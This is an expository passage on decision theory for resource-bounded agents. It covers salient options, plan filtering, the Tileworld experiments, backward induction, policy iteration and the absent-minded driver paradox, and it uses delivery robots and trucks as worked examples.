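The philosopher Paul Weirich answers Pollock by keeping the rule to choose the best option but applying it only to the agent's salient options, which are the ones that stand out when it decides. For a person, these are usually options that came to mind or that somebody mentioned. For a robot, they could be the options on a list that its program has built by the time the robot must act.

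The list of plans an agent has in view is finite, so it has a best member if each plan has a definite expected value. The agent compares the first two plans, keeps the better one, compares that with the third, and so on, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n plans. If several plans tie for best, the agent can choose any of them. This answers both of Pollock's objections, because a best plan exists and the agent can find it.

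The extension argument no longer rules out every plan either. If the office robot has thought only of the two deliveries, it goes to office 1. Going to office 2 and recharging is worth more, but that plan doesn't rule out office 1 until the robot thinks of it. Once the robot thinks of recharging, its choice depends on which combinations of delivery and recharging it considers.

| Plans in view | Choice | Expected value |
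|---|---|---|
| Office 1; office 2 | Office 1 | 10 |
| The same, plus office 2 with a recharge | Office 2, recharge | 13 |
| The same, plus office 1 with a recharge | Office 1, recharge | 15 |

In the second row, the robot picks the best plan in view but goes to the wrong office because the list of plans is lopsided. The same thing happens with the truck if the agent never thinks of making two trips.

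Weirich's rule therefore needs a second rule for deciding which plans go on the list. A sensible one is that when an agent adds an errand to one plan, it should also try adding it to the competing plans. This works for a few errands, but ten independent errands form 1,024 combinations and twenty form about a million. The agent has to leave most of them off the list, and the rule to choose the best option on the list doesn't specify which.

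Weirich argues that choosing among salient options has the virtues of locally global planning, Pollock's own proposal, without some of its drawbacks. The office robot example suggests one possible advantage. Both deliveries are better than staying put, so an agent that only looks for improvements could adopt either one, while an agent that takes the best option in view goes to office 1. The difference may be small in practice, since Pollock's agent can switch to office 1 as soon as it notices that this is an improvement. Weirich also accepts that decision theory should let agents settle for improvements when they cannot realistically optimize over all their options.

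### Adopted plans as a filter

An agent can also use the plans it has already adopted to decide which options to consider. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed an agent that does this. (Martha Pollack is not John Pollock.) They start from the fact that thinking takes time, during which the world may change. Someone who plans to attend a meeting should spend her time working out how to get there and ignore options that would make her miss it.

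Their agent stores its beliefs, its desires and its adopted plans, along with a library of recipes for achieving various effects. It chooses what to do in five steps:

1. A means-end reasoner looks at each unfinished plan and proposes ways to fill it in. If the agent plans to read a certain book today, the reasoner may propose the library and the bookshop.
2. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the agent notices a change around it, whether welcome or threatening.
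3. A compatibility filter checks every proposed option against the adopted plans and blocks those that conflict with them.
4. An override mechanism checks the same options for signs that they deserve attention anyway. If a conflicting option triggers the override, the agent reopens the plan that stands in its way.
5. The agent deliberates about the options that remain. The ones it chooses become part of its plans, and so help to filter the next set of options.

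The filter helps only if it takes less work than the deliberation it prevents. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking whether two acts overlap in time or place, which a program can do quickly even for long lists. They allow the filter to sometimes let a conflict through or block a harmless option.

The office robot shows how the filter saves effort. Suppose the copier has one sheet of paper left, so the robot can deliver to only one office. It compares the two deliveries and adopts the one to office 1. When it then notices that its battery is low, recharging passes the filter and the robot adds it, for a total of 15. Going to office 2 and recharging conflicts with the adopted delivery, so the robot doesn't evaluate that combination. With ten independent errands, comparing every combination for both offices would require evaluating 2,048 plans. With the filter, the robot evaluates the two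 deliveries and then the ten errands, one at a time. The extension argument doesn't apply, because the robot no longer considers the delivery it rejected.

The filter blocks a better plan if the charging station is next to office 2. As before, recharging is worth 4 more after a delivery there. The robot adopts the plan to deliver to office 1, worth 10, and then adds the recharge, for a total of 15. Delivering to office 2 and recharging would have been worth 17.

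Other losses could be much larger. Suppose the robot has time for one more job and has already decided to dust the shelves, worth 3, when a request comes from the first-aid room for medicine, worth 50. Without an override, the filter blocks the delivery and the robot dusts the shelves. The designer can prevent this by having any request from the first-aid room trigger the override. The robot can easily detect such a request and doesn't need to work out the value of the delivery first.

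Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reopens a plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it does not. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal's display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
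| She could repair the old tube, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because the thinking costs more than it gains |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would probably fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution doesn't pay |
| A spare tube of a different, worse kind | Uses the tube she brought | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare that is easy to compare | Uses the tube she brought | Boldness doesn't pay |
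| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would disrupt important work | Uses the tube she brought | Boldness pays |

In the last case Rosie uses the worse tube, and she would have chosen the other one if she had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues do not count this against her design, because thinking and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

Rosie cannot know which row she is in until she has done the thinking, so the designer has to set the override by averages. Let q be the chance that reconsidering changes the plan, G the average gain when it does, and c the cost of reconsidering. Reopening the plan pays on average if

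q × G > c.

Suppose reconsidering loses Rosie 3 units of value. If spare tubes are better half the time, but only by 1, reconsidering gains her 0.5 on average, so she should ignore them. If a cheaper repair is right in 60% of cases and saves 15 when it is, reconsidering gains 9 on average, so the override should respond. Each policy will sometimes be wrong. Bratman and colleagues point out that tuning the override to avoid one kind of error increases the risk of the other. They add that an override that responded only when a change was worthwhile would make deliberation unnecessary, because the agent could take the new option every time it responded.

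### The value of an option given existing plans

Bratman and colleagues also want plans to be partial, so that the agent settles on an end and chooses the means later. The more detail an agent adds to its plans, the more options the filter blocks. For example, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan just to buy the book.

Partial plans help in the charging station case. The robot can adopt the plan to deliver the copy and leave the choice of office open until it has to set off. If it thinks of recharging before then, both offices are still available and it can find the plan worth 17.

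Horty and Pollack (2001), in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans*, study how to value an option for an agent that already has plans, some only partly specified. They observe that an option may be more or less desirable in that context than in isolation. The natural measure is the difference the option makes to what the agent already intends, which resembles Pollock's marginal expected value. In the robot example, the value of a recharge depends on how much the robot has already decided.

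| Already decided | Value without recharge | Value with recharge | What the recharge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Deliver to office 2 | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| Deliver, office still open | 10 | 17 | 7 |

The last row assumes that the robot picks the better office in each case, so adding the recharge changes its destination. Leaving the choice of office open therefore makes the robot 2 points better off than settling on office 1 early. However, it must compare the offices again whenever a new errand comes up.

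In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy models mathematically how intentions simplify a choice. He represents each option as a lottery that gives the probability of each prize in each state of the world. An intention is a set of prizes, and the agent aims to get one of them. If the agent has several intentions, they must all share at least one prize.

Intentions simplify the choice in two ways. In the first, which Roy calls cleaning, the agent sets a threshold p between 0 and 1 and drops every lottery whose probability of yielding an intended prize is below p. With p = 1 it keeps only lotteries that guarantee success, and with p = 0 it drops nothing and chooses like an ordinary maximizer of expected value. The second is clustering, in which the agent groups lotteries that are likely to succeed in the same way. The threshold for clustering must be above one half, so that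 no lottery can belong to two groups.

Suppose an agent intends to get a certain book today and sets both thresholds at 0.8.

| Option | Library copy | Bookshop copy | No book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the library | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Take the bus to the bookshop | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Cycle to the bookshop | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ask a friend who will pass both | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 1 |

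Cleaning removes staying at home. Clustering then puts the bus and the bicycle together, because both will probably get the agent a copy from the bookshop. Asking the friend goes into a separate group, for options that will probably succeed but not in any one particular way. The agent now has three options to compare instead of five, and it can decide later how to travel. In Roy's full model the reduction is much greater, because every possible mixture of probabilities counts as an option. Clustering sorts these infinitely many options into a finite number of groups, so if the agent can rank the groups, at least one is best.

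However, cleaning can remove the best option. For example, an option with a 0.75 chance of the book and a 0.25 chance of something far more valuable falls below the threshold. Cleaning also disrupts the usual proof that a consistent agent's choices maximize expected value, which relies on intermediate lotteries that the agent may have dropped. Roy restores the result only when every dropped lottery has an equally good one among those that remain.

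Clustering also can't represent some preferences. If taking the bus and cycling are in the same group, a ranking of groups can't show that the library is better than taking the bus but worse than cycling. Roy leaves open how an agent could quickly rank groups in a way that fits its preferences. His model also covers only a single moment of choice, so it doesn't address when to give up an intention, which is what the override is for.

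### The Tileworld experiments

Whether a filter helps depends on how often better options appear and how much effort it takes to consider them. Both vary between environments, so Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world in which they could control them, described in *Introducing the Tileworld*. A robot pushes tiles around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes, while objects appear and disappear unpredictably at rates the experimenter sets. They expected the best way of controlling the robot's reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

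Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that performance depended on how strongly the agent was committed to its plans, how fast the world changed, how much information the agent had, and how reliably its acts worked.

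Martha Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports that her team later repeated and extended this work in a richer Tileworld. The robot in the original version had little to deliberate about, because it had only one type of goal and earned the same score however it filled a hole. The new robot also had to refuel and build stockpiles, and it earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. It could carry several tiles at once instead of pushing one, but it burned fuel faster when it carried more.

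The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change. At the lowest level of commitment, the robot interrupted its work to weigh every change it noticed. At the highest, it seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan. Each combination had 51 trials, for a total of 7,854. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the robot needs to move one unit of distance.

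The more committed robots generally scored higher. The table compares the most and least committed robots at seven of the eleven rates of change. The t statistic is the difference between their average scores divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance.

| Rate of change | t statistic | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | below 0.15 |
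| 3 | 3.13 | below 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | below 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | below 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | below 0.0005 |
| 50 | 2.26 | below 0.02 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | below 0.25 |

The most committed robot had the higher average score at every rate, but the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because a robot could sometimes complete every task whatever its strategy. In the fastest world, both robots failed at nearly every task.

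The advantage also grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a faster world, more options appear and there is less time to consider them, so thinking less helps more. But the robot also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good one. Beyond a certain point, the scores did not improve with more commitment or worsen with less.

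These early results come from a deliberately artificial world, and Pollack describes the differences as "not enormous". The results support the claim that an agent can gain by ignoring options that conflict with its plans, even though it will sometimes miss a better one. But they don't show which override setting would be best for another robot, because that depends on how fast the robot thinks and what it stands to lose.

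### Options the agent never considers

A careless agent can satisfy Weirich's rule by considering very few options. Suppose the office robot has time for one more job and thinks only of dusting. Dusting is then the best option in view, so the robot satisfies the rule even though it leaves the medicine on the counter. The rule is harder to satisfy for a robot that considers more options, because its choice must be the best of a larger set.

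Weirich's broader account of limited agents suggests a reply. According to Morton's (2005) review of *Realistic Decision Theory*, Weirich distinguishes a choice, the act of selecting something from a list, from a decision, the process that leads to it. Someone who has strong evidence of a coming crash but sells his shares because of a horoscope makes the right choice through a bad decision. Weirich's rule is that agents with limited powers should make a reasonable effort to correct whatever relevant mistakes they can, then maximize utility. If overlooking an option counts as such a mistake, the robot chose correctly from its list but decided badly, because it could easily have checked for requests from the first-aid room.

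This reply leaves much of the difficulty in deciding what counts as "reasonable effort". Morton thinks most people can't reliably tell which of their mistakes they could correct, or what correcting them would take. He suspects that there may be no rules for good decisions, just as there are principles for weighing evidence but no rules that tell people what to believe.

A designer is in a better position than the agent, because she can test the program on many past cases and see which kinds of option it tends to miss. Morton reads Pollock as asking how best to design agents with limited memory and calculating power. On that approach, the designer can require the agent to check certain sources before every decision, so the agent does not have to judge whether it has looked hard enough.

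Another difficulty is that whoever controls which options an agent considers can influence its choice without changing its preferences. Economists and marketing researchers have long studied people who choose from only some of the available alternatives. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) examines models in which the decision maker picks her preferred item from a consideration set, the alternatives she pays attention to. If a manager gives the robot a list of jobs that leaves out the medicine, the robot will choose the best of the others.

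A person can also steer the robot by telling it something true. If someone points out that it could go to office 2 and then recharge, the robot may switch from office 1 to office 2, as in the second row of the first table. The companion rule protects it here, because the robot would also consider recharging after going to office 1 and would find that plan worth 15.

No rule can make an agent choose an option it doesn't know about, so this problem is not unique to Weirich's proposal. The design by Bratman and colleagues gives some protection, because the agent generates options from its own unfinished plans and from what it observes. But the filter favors whoever gets to the agent first. Once the robot has accepted a trivial errand, the filter protects that errand against later, better requests. The designer therefore has to decide which requests can trigger the override and who may make them.

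Looking for more plans is also one of the agent's options. Suppose the best plan in view is worth 10, and another minute of looking would subtract 1 from the value of the outcome and have a 0.2 chance of revealing a plan worth 18. The expected gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than 1, so the agent should keep looking. If the chance were 0.1, the expected gain would be only 0.8, and the agent should act now. But the agent has to estimate these figures for plans it hasn't thought of yet. Estimating takes time too, so the agent would first have to decide whether to do it, and that decision would raise the same problem, starting a regress.

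The best reply is that the agent needs a good habit rather than a calculation. A repairer may look around longer on an expensive job without working out the value of each extra minute, and a designer can give a robot a similar standing rule. Weirich's general advice is to consider the time and effort of deciding when choosing how to decide. Morton notes the surprising consequence that it might be rational to decide early in life never to maximize again. Expected value would then justify the agent's habits, but the agent would no longer use it to choose.

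Such habits could improve with experience. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could make its override less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. But the agent can easily record wasted time, whereas it learns of a missed opportunity only if the better option later comes to its attention. It will therefore tend to become too bold. A designer could correct for this by having the agent examine a random sample of the options it has discarded. If each examination costs 3 and the agent examines one discarded option in twenty, the average cost is 0.15 per discarded option.

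## Choosing one act at a time, with later acts taken into account

The repairs so far keep Pollock's assumption that an agent should choose between plans. Another response to the truck case is that the agent still chooses single acts, but values each act partly by what it will do afterwards. McDermott (2008), in *Are Plans Necessary?*, contrasts choosing between the acts available now with choosing between plans that extend into the future.

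An act's continuation value is the expected value of what the agent will do after it. Suppose the agent carries the gold first, and q is the chance that it will then make a second trip for the silver. Carrying the gold is worth

45 + 35q.

The joint trip leaves nothing to fetch, so it is still worth 67. Carrying the gold first is better if 35q is more than 22, so q must be above about 0.63. If q is only one half, carrying the gold first is worth 62.5, so the agent should load both metals.

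Continuation values also help the delivery vehicle, whose result depended on whether it first decided when to recharge or where. If it values each option by the best plan still available after choosing it, recharging before delivering is worth 18 and delivering first is worth 17. Likewise, the nearby station is worth 18 and the cheap one 17. Whichever decision it makes first, the vehicle ends up recharging at the nearby station before delivering, which is the plan worth 18.

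The extension argument no longer works either. The office robot will recharge no matter which office it visits, so office 1 is worth 15 and office 2 is worth 13. If useful errands never run out, both totals may be infinite, and then the robot can't compare them. Designers usually prevent this by discounting, which means multiplying the value of each later step by a factor below 1. If the robot will earn 5 a day from tomorrow onwards and the daily factor is 0.99, those errands are worth 495 in total. Office 1 is then worth 505 and office 2 is worth 503.

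### Plans as predictions

Pollock could reply that q is high only because the agent already plans to come back, so choosing one act at a time still relies on a plan. This is partly right, because estimating q requires considering what the agent will do later, and an agent that intends to fetch the silver has a good reason to expect that it will.

But the agent doesn't need to have adopted the plan to expect that it will make the second trip. Once the gold is across, fetching the silver is worth 35 and staying put is worth nothing, so an agent that chooses well at that point will go. The agent can predict this now from what it knows about its own preferences.

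A prediction can also be much less detailed than a plan. An experienced driver may know that an hour with an empty truck usually brings in about 20 without knowing which job will turn up. She can use that figure as a continuation value even though she has no plan for the hour. An agent can therefore choose between single acts, but it still has to estimate what its later acts will be worth.

### What an agent would do and what it could do

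The chance q can be low because the truck may break down or because the agent may simply fail to go back. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the second kind of failure should count. Their usual example is Professor Procrastinate, who would accept an invitation to review a book and then never write the review. In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019), he is the best person for the job, and if he accepted and did not write, nobody would review the book.

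Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, declining is worth 4 because someone else will then write one, and having no review is worth 0. If w is the chance that he would write the review after accepting, accepting is worth 10w. He should accept if w is above 0.4, just as the agent should take the gold first if q is above 0.63.

Actualists evaluate an act by what the agent would actually do after it. For them w is close to 0, so the professor ought to decline. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. In the truck case, an actualist uses the agent's real chance of returning, while a possibilist ignores any part of the chance of not returning that the agent could remove by choosing differently later.

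Actualism seems to contradict itself here. Its defenders Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter concede that the professor ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write, though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to say no only because he would not write after saying yes. If he did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold, so he would not have broken an obligation to decline.

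They also separate evaluating options from choosing which options to compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that the right set of options depends on exactly which question one wants to answer. "Should he accept?" requires comparing accepting with declining, while "Should he accept and write?" requires comparing whole courses of action. An actualist can therefore evaluate plans as well as acts, and may approve a plan while rejecting its first step.

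That is awkward for an agent that has to act on the verdicts, and both theories carry practical risks. A possibilist robot will start errands that it won't finish. An actualist robot may use its own bad habits to justify worse choices, and its forecasts may be self-confirming. Suppose it estimates q from how often it has made second trips. If it has never made one, it sets q at 0 and loads both metals, so it never gathers evidence that it would have gone back.

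A designer can do better than either by asking why q is low. If other people often need the truck in the afternoon, the robot should take q as given. If the robot's own program abandons second trips, the designer should correct the program and then use the higher value of q.

### Working backwards

An agent that will choose well at every later step can calculate its continuation values instead of guessing them. The method is backward induction: work out the best act at the last step, then use its value to find the best act one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the general formula in the 1950s. Let V(s, t) be the most the agent can expect from step t onwards if it is in state s. Then

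V(s, t) = max over acts a of [ r(s, a) + Σ prob(s′/s, a) × V(s′, t + 1) ].

Here r(s, a) is what the agent gains immediately from act a, and prob(s′/s, a) is the chance that the act leads to state s′. The sum over all the states that might come next is the act's continuation value.

In the truck example with a third job worth 20, an hour for each task, and all three jobs still to do, the calculation runs as follows:

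| Hours left | Gold first | Both loads first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 + 0 = 45 | 67 + 0 = 67 |
| 2 | 45 + 35 = 80 | 67 + 20 = 87 |
| 3 | 45 + 55 = 100 | 67 + 20 = 87 |

The second number in each sum is the value of the best use of the remaining time. With one hour left after fetching the gold, the best use is to fetch the silver. With two hours left, the agent can fetch the silver and do the third job, which are together worth 55. The agent compares only single acts, yet it finds the same values as the earlier comparison of whole plans.

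The method works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Any plan consists of a first act and a continuation from each state that might follow. If the agent replaces one of those continuations with a better one, the value of the whole plan can't fall, because the formula multiplies each continuation's value by a probability, which is never negative. The agent can therefore discard every inferior continuation before it considers the first act.

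This takes far less computation than comparing every policy. Suppose there are 10 states, 3 acts and 5 steps. A policy names an act for each state at each step, so it contains 50 instructions, and there are 3^50 possible policies, or about 7 × 10^23. A computer that checked a billion policies a second would need over 20 million years. Backward induction considers 3 acts in each of 10 states at each of 5 steps, and for each act it adds up one term for each of the 10 possible next states, which makes 5 × 10 × 3 × 10 = 1,500 terms in total.

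### Checking one change at a time

An agent can also start from a complete policy and test it. By the one-step deviation principle, a policy is best if the agent can't gain anywhere by changing a single act and following the policy afterwards. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call this the "no single improvement" property in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

To see why it holds, suppose a policy passes the test but another policy does better. The two agree after the last step at which they differ, so the better policy's act at that step is a single deviation from the first policy. Single deviations don't help, so replacing that act with the first policy's act loses nothing. Repeating this for each earlier step, working backward, turns the better policy into the first one without losing any value, which contradicts the assumption that it did better.

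The proof assumes that the agent ranks outcomes by expected value, keeps the same values throughout, and has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets anything it once knew, including what it has already done. The process must also end, or else rewards must never exceed some fixed size and the agent must discount later ones, so that very distant changes hardly matter. Without this last condition, a bad policy can pass the test. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it never switches itself off and 0 otherwise. Switching off at every opportunity passes, because staying on for one more day and then switching off still earns 0.

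The agent must also test states that its policy would never reach. Suppose the truck agent has two hours, and its policy is to load both metals together but go home if only one is left. At the start, the joint trip is worth 67, while carrying the gold alone and then following the policy is worth 45, so the joint trip passes. The mistake is the instruction to go home when one metal is left, a situation that never comes up under the policy. If only the silver were left, fetching it would be worth 35 and going home would be worth nothing.

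Once the agent corrects that instruction, carrying the gold first is worth 80 and the joint trip no longer passes. This two-stage correction is an example of policy iteration. The agent calculates the value of its current policy from every state. It then checks whether any act in each state would do better, assuming it follows the old policy afterwards, and changes the instruction wherever it finds one. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state, and better from any state where the agent changed the instruction.

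The proof builds up the new policy one step at a time. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as following the old one throughout, because the agent chose the new acts to make this true. By the same reasoning, two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on. If the process ends, or the agent discounts later rewards, the values in this sequence converge to the value of the new policy.

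With finitely many states and acts, there are finitely many policies that depend on the state alone. Each round produces a better one, so the agent must eventually stop. Its final policy satisfies Bellman's equation in every state, and no other policy is better. The agent can't get stuck at a local optimum by making small improvements, because it can correct every instruction and knows which state it is in when it uses one.

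The delivery vehicle can get stuck on a worse plan when it lacks that knowledge. Suppose one program chooses the order and another chooses the station, and neither has access to the other's choice. Delivering first and using the station across town is worth 17. Changing only the order lowers the value to 12, and changing only the station lowers it to 4, so neither change helps by itself, although recharging first at the nearby station is worth 18. Piccione and Rubinstein have an example with the same structure, in which a person forgets his first move before making the second. If the vehicle could remember the order, it would have a separate instruction for choosing the station after deciding to recharge first. It could correct that instruction without changing the others, and would then find that recharging first is better.

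### When the states are too many

Backward induction makes the work grow roughly with the square of the number of states instead of exponentially. With n states, k acts and T steps, the agent sums T × k × n² terms. This doesn't help much when the states are combinations of features, because each new on-off feature doubles n and multiplies the work by four, so ten new features multiply it by about a million.

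For Pollock's agent with 10^90 situations, and the same three acts and five steps, the calculation would have about 10^181 terms. That is a tiny fraction of the number of policies, but no machine could add up that many terms, or even store one value for each situation.

The agent can ignore states it has no chance of reaching soon, but the number of cases still grows quickly. If it has 3 acts and each can turn out in 2 ways, there are 6 cases one step ahead, about 60 million ten steps ahead, and more than 10^15 twenty steps ahead. The agent eventually has to stop and estimate the remaining continuation value. Looking a few steps ahead may be enough if the estimate is good, but a poor estimate will mislead the agent in the same way as a planning period that ends too early.

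Hidden facts increase the number of states further. In Pollock's puzzle about greasy blocks, the agent can't see which blocks are greasy, so its next act has to depend on the probability it assigns to each possibility. Each combination of probabilities counts as a separate state. Pollock calculates that for 300 blocks the agent could reach more than 10^744 of them. He surveyed the planning programs of the time and found none that could solve the puzzle.

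### Resolute and sophisticated agents

Backward induction may not lead to the plan that the agent ranks highest at the start, even in a tiny problem. One reason is that the agent's preferences may violate expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of $4,000, but prefers a 0.2 chance of $4,000 to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. Many people share these preferences, yet no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000). The second requires 0.2 × U(4,000) > 0.25 × U(3,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8 × U(4,000) > U(3,000), which contradicts the first.

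Now suppose the agent faces the choice in two stages. There is a 0.25 chance that a door will open, and behind it the agent may take $3,000 or a 0.8 chance of $4,000. Before it knows whether the door will open, planning to gamble gives it a 0.2 chance of $4,000, which it prefers to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. But if the door does open, it prefers the certain $3,000, even though its plan already allowed for the door opening.

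A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the $3,000, so it treats the gamble as unavailable and picks the best plan it will carry out. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this approach to Robert Strotz's 1956 work, which treats a person as a series of selves, none of whom controls the later ones. A sophisticated agent might pay someone to remove the $3,000 before the door opens. A resolute agent, of the kind the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, plans to gamble and sticks to the plan, so it gets what it wanted at the start without paying anyone.

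The objection to resolution is that the agent at the open door gives up something it now prefers for the sake of a ranking it no longer has. Resolution is easy to build, since the designer can store the plan and prevent the program from reconsidering it. But it is a good idea only if the earlier preferences should override the later ones. An agent that maximizes expected value avoids the conflict, because multiplying the values of both options by 0.25 can't change their order.

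### The absent-minded driver

An agent that maximizes expected value can still run into trouble if it forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

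He must give himself the same instruction for both exits. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, and no fixed instruction gets him home. If he can choose at random, say by rolling a die at each junction, he can do better. Let p be the chance that he continues. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

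The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing helps only because the driver may face the same situation twice without knowing it. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) notes that without such absent-mindedness, there is always a strategy that reaches the best possible payoff without randomizing.

Now suppose he arrives at a junction and thinks again. On his plan he reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first and 0.4 to being at the second. If he can choose a new p for the rest of the drive, its expected payoff is

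0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

The best p is now 1/3, not 2/3, so he wants to abandon his plan, although he knew all along that he would reach a junction. But a lower p makes it less likely that he has already passed a junction, which changes the best p again. The only value of p that he wouldn't revise is 4/9, which means exiting with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the original one.

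Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver at one junction can decide only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Suppose he expects to follow his plan at the other junction, continuing with probability 2/3. He then gives probability 0.6 to being at the first junction and 0.4 to being at the second. If he exits now, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues now, he expects 2 at the first junction (a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1) and 1 at the second, for an overall expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

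Itzhak Gilboa reaches the same plan in a different way. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that one should describe the problem so that the same decision point never occurs twice on one journey. The driver becomes two agents, either of whom may be the first to act. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer their critics and object that Gilboa's version also has a solution in which one agent exits and the other continues. This solution is worth 2, which the real driver can't achieve. They also see no compelling reason why a driver who changes his mind must assume that he would not also change it at the next junction.

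Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, asks in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* why the driver should deliberate at the junction at all, since he could remember or recalculate the best plan and carry it out. He adds that if the driver can't randomize, no plan passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. A driver who always continues would expect 2 from exiting, and one who always exits would know he was at the first junction and expect 4 from continuing this once. Always continuing is still the better plan.

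Dai's answer is right for a designer, who chooses what the driver will do at every junction. A driver built to continue with probability 2/3 does better on average than one who exits with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that committing to the original plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". How the driver should reason at the junction is still disputed, and the method of Aumann and colleagues has a weakness as a guide to choice. The best plan passes their test whenever the driver can randomize, but in other problems with imperfect recall, worse plans also pass, as with the two programs in the delivery vehicle.

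Changing one act while holding the others fixed can also make payoffs seem possible when no plan achieves them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) observes that a driver who continues once and then exits acts differently at two junctions he can't tell apart. He could not have chosen this at the start, because every strategy has the same instruction for both junctions.

The simplest remedy is to improve the driver's memory. An on-off switch that records whether he has passed the first junction would let him exit at the second every time, raising his payoff from 4/3 to 4. Piccione and Rubinstein assume he has no such device, but an engineer would normally install one.

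Sometimes she can't. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that have to delete private data and programs that run as many copies that don't communicate. Suppose a company puts the same content-recommending program on many phones to find out what people like. If every copy follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the company learns little. So the copies have to randomize, and the company should choose their probabilities jointly.

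### Copies that must answer differently

Wei Dai had earlier proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what would logically follow if its program gave a certain output to a certain input. This takes copies of the agent into account, since identical programs give the same output to the same input. Dai expected that an agent that chose each output this way would end up with the best overall strategy, but he then found a counterexample.

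Someone makes two copies of you, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and if they choose the same, neither gets anything. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 would match its choice, both options look worthless. If it thinks that copy 2 would do the opposite, A and B look equally good, and it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

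Dai's solution was to have the program ignore its number at first and choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. There are four:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings tie. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way and settle on, say, the third row. Each then looks up its own number and gives the answer listed there. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule as choosing the mapping f with the highest value of

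EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to that history if it implements f. After finding the best mapping once, the agent can answer any input without calculating expected values again.

One could repair the earlier version by building in the expectation that copy 1 will say A and copy 2 will say B. Each copy would then give the right answer by considering only its own output. But whoever built in that expectation would already have chosen the third row of the table.

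Changing one act at a time works here if the copies take turns. If the starting policy has both say A, copy 2 switches to B and the process stops. If both look for an improvement at the same time, they both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and so on forever. Policy iteration can safely change many instructions at once because each continuation value already depends on the state the agent will be in. Simultaneous changes aren't safe for the copies because neither can observe what the other has done.

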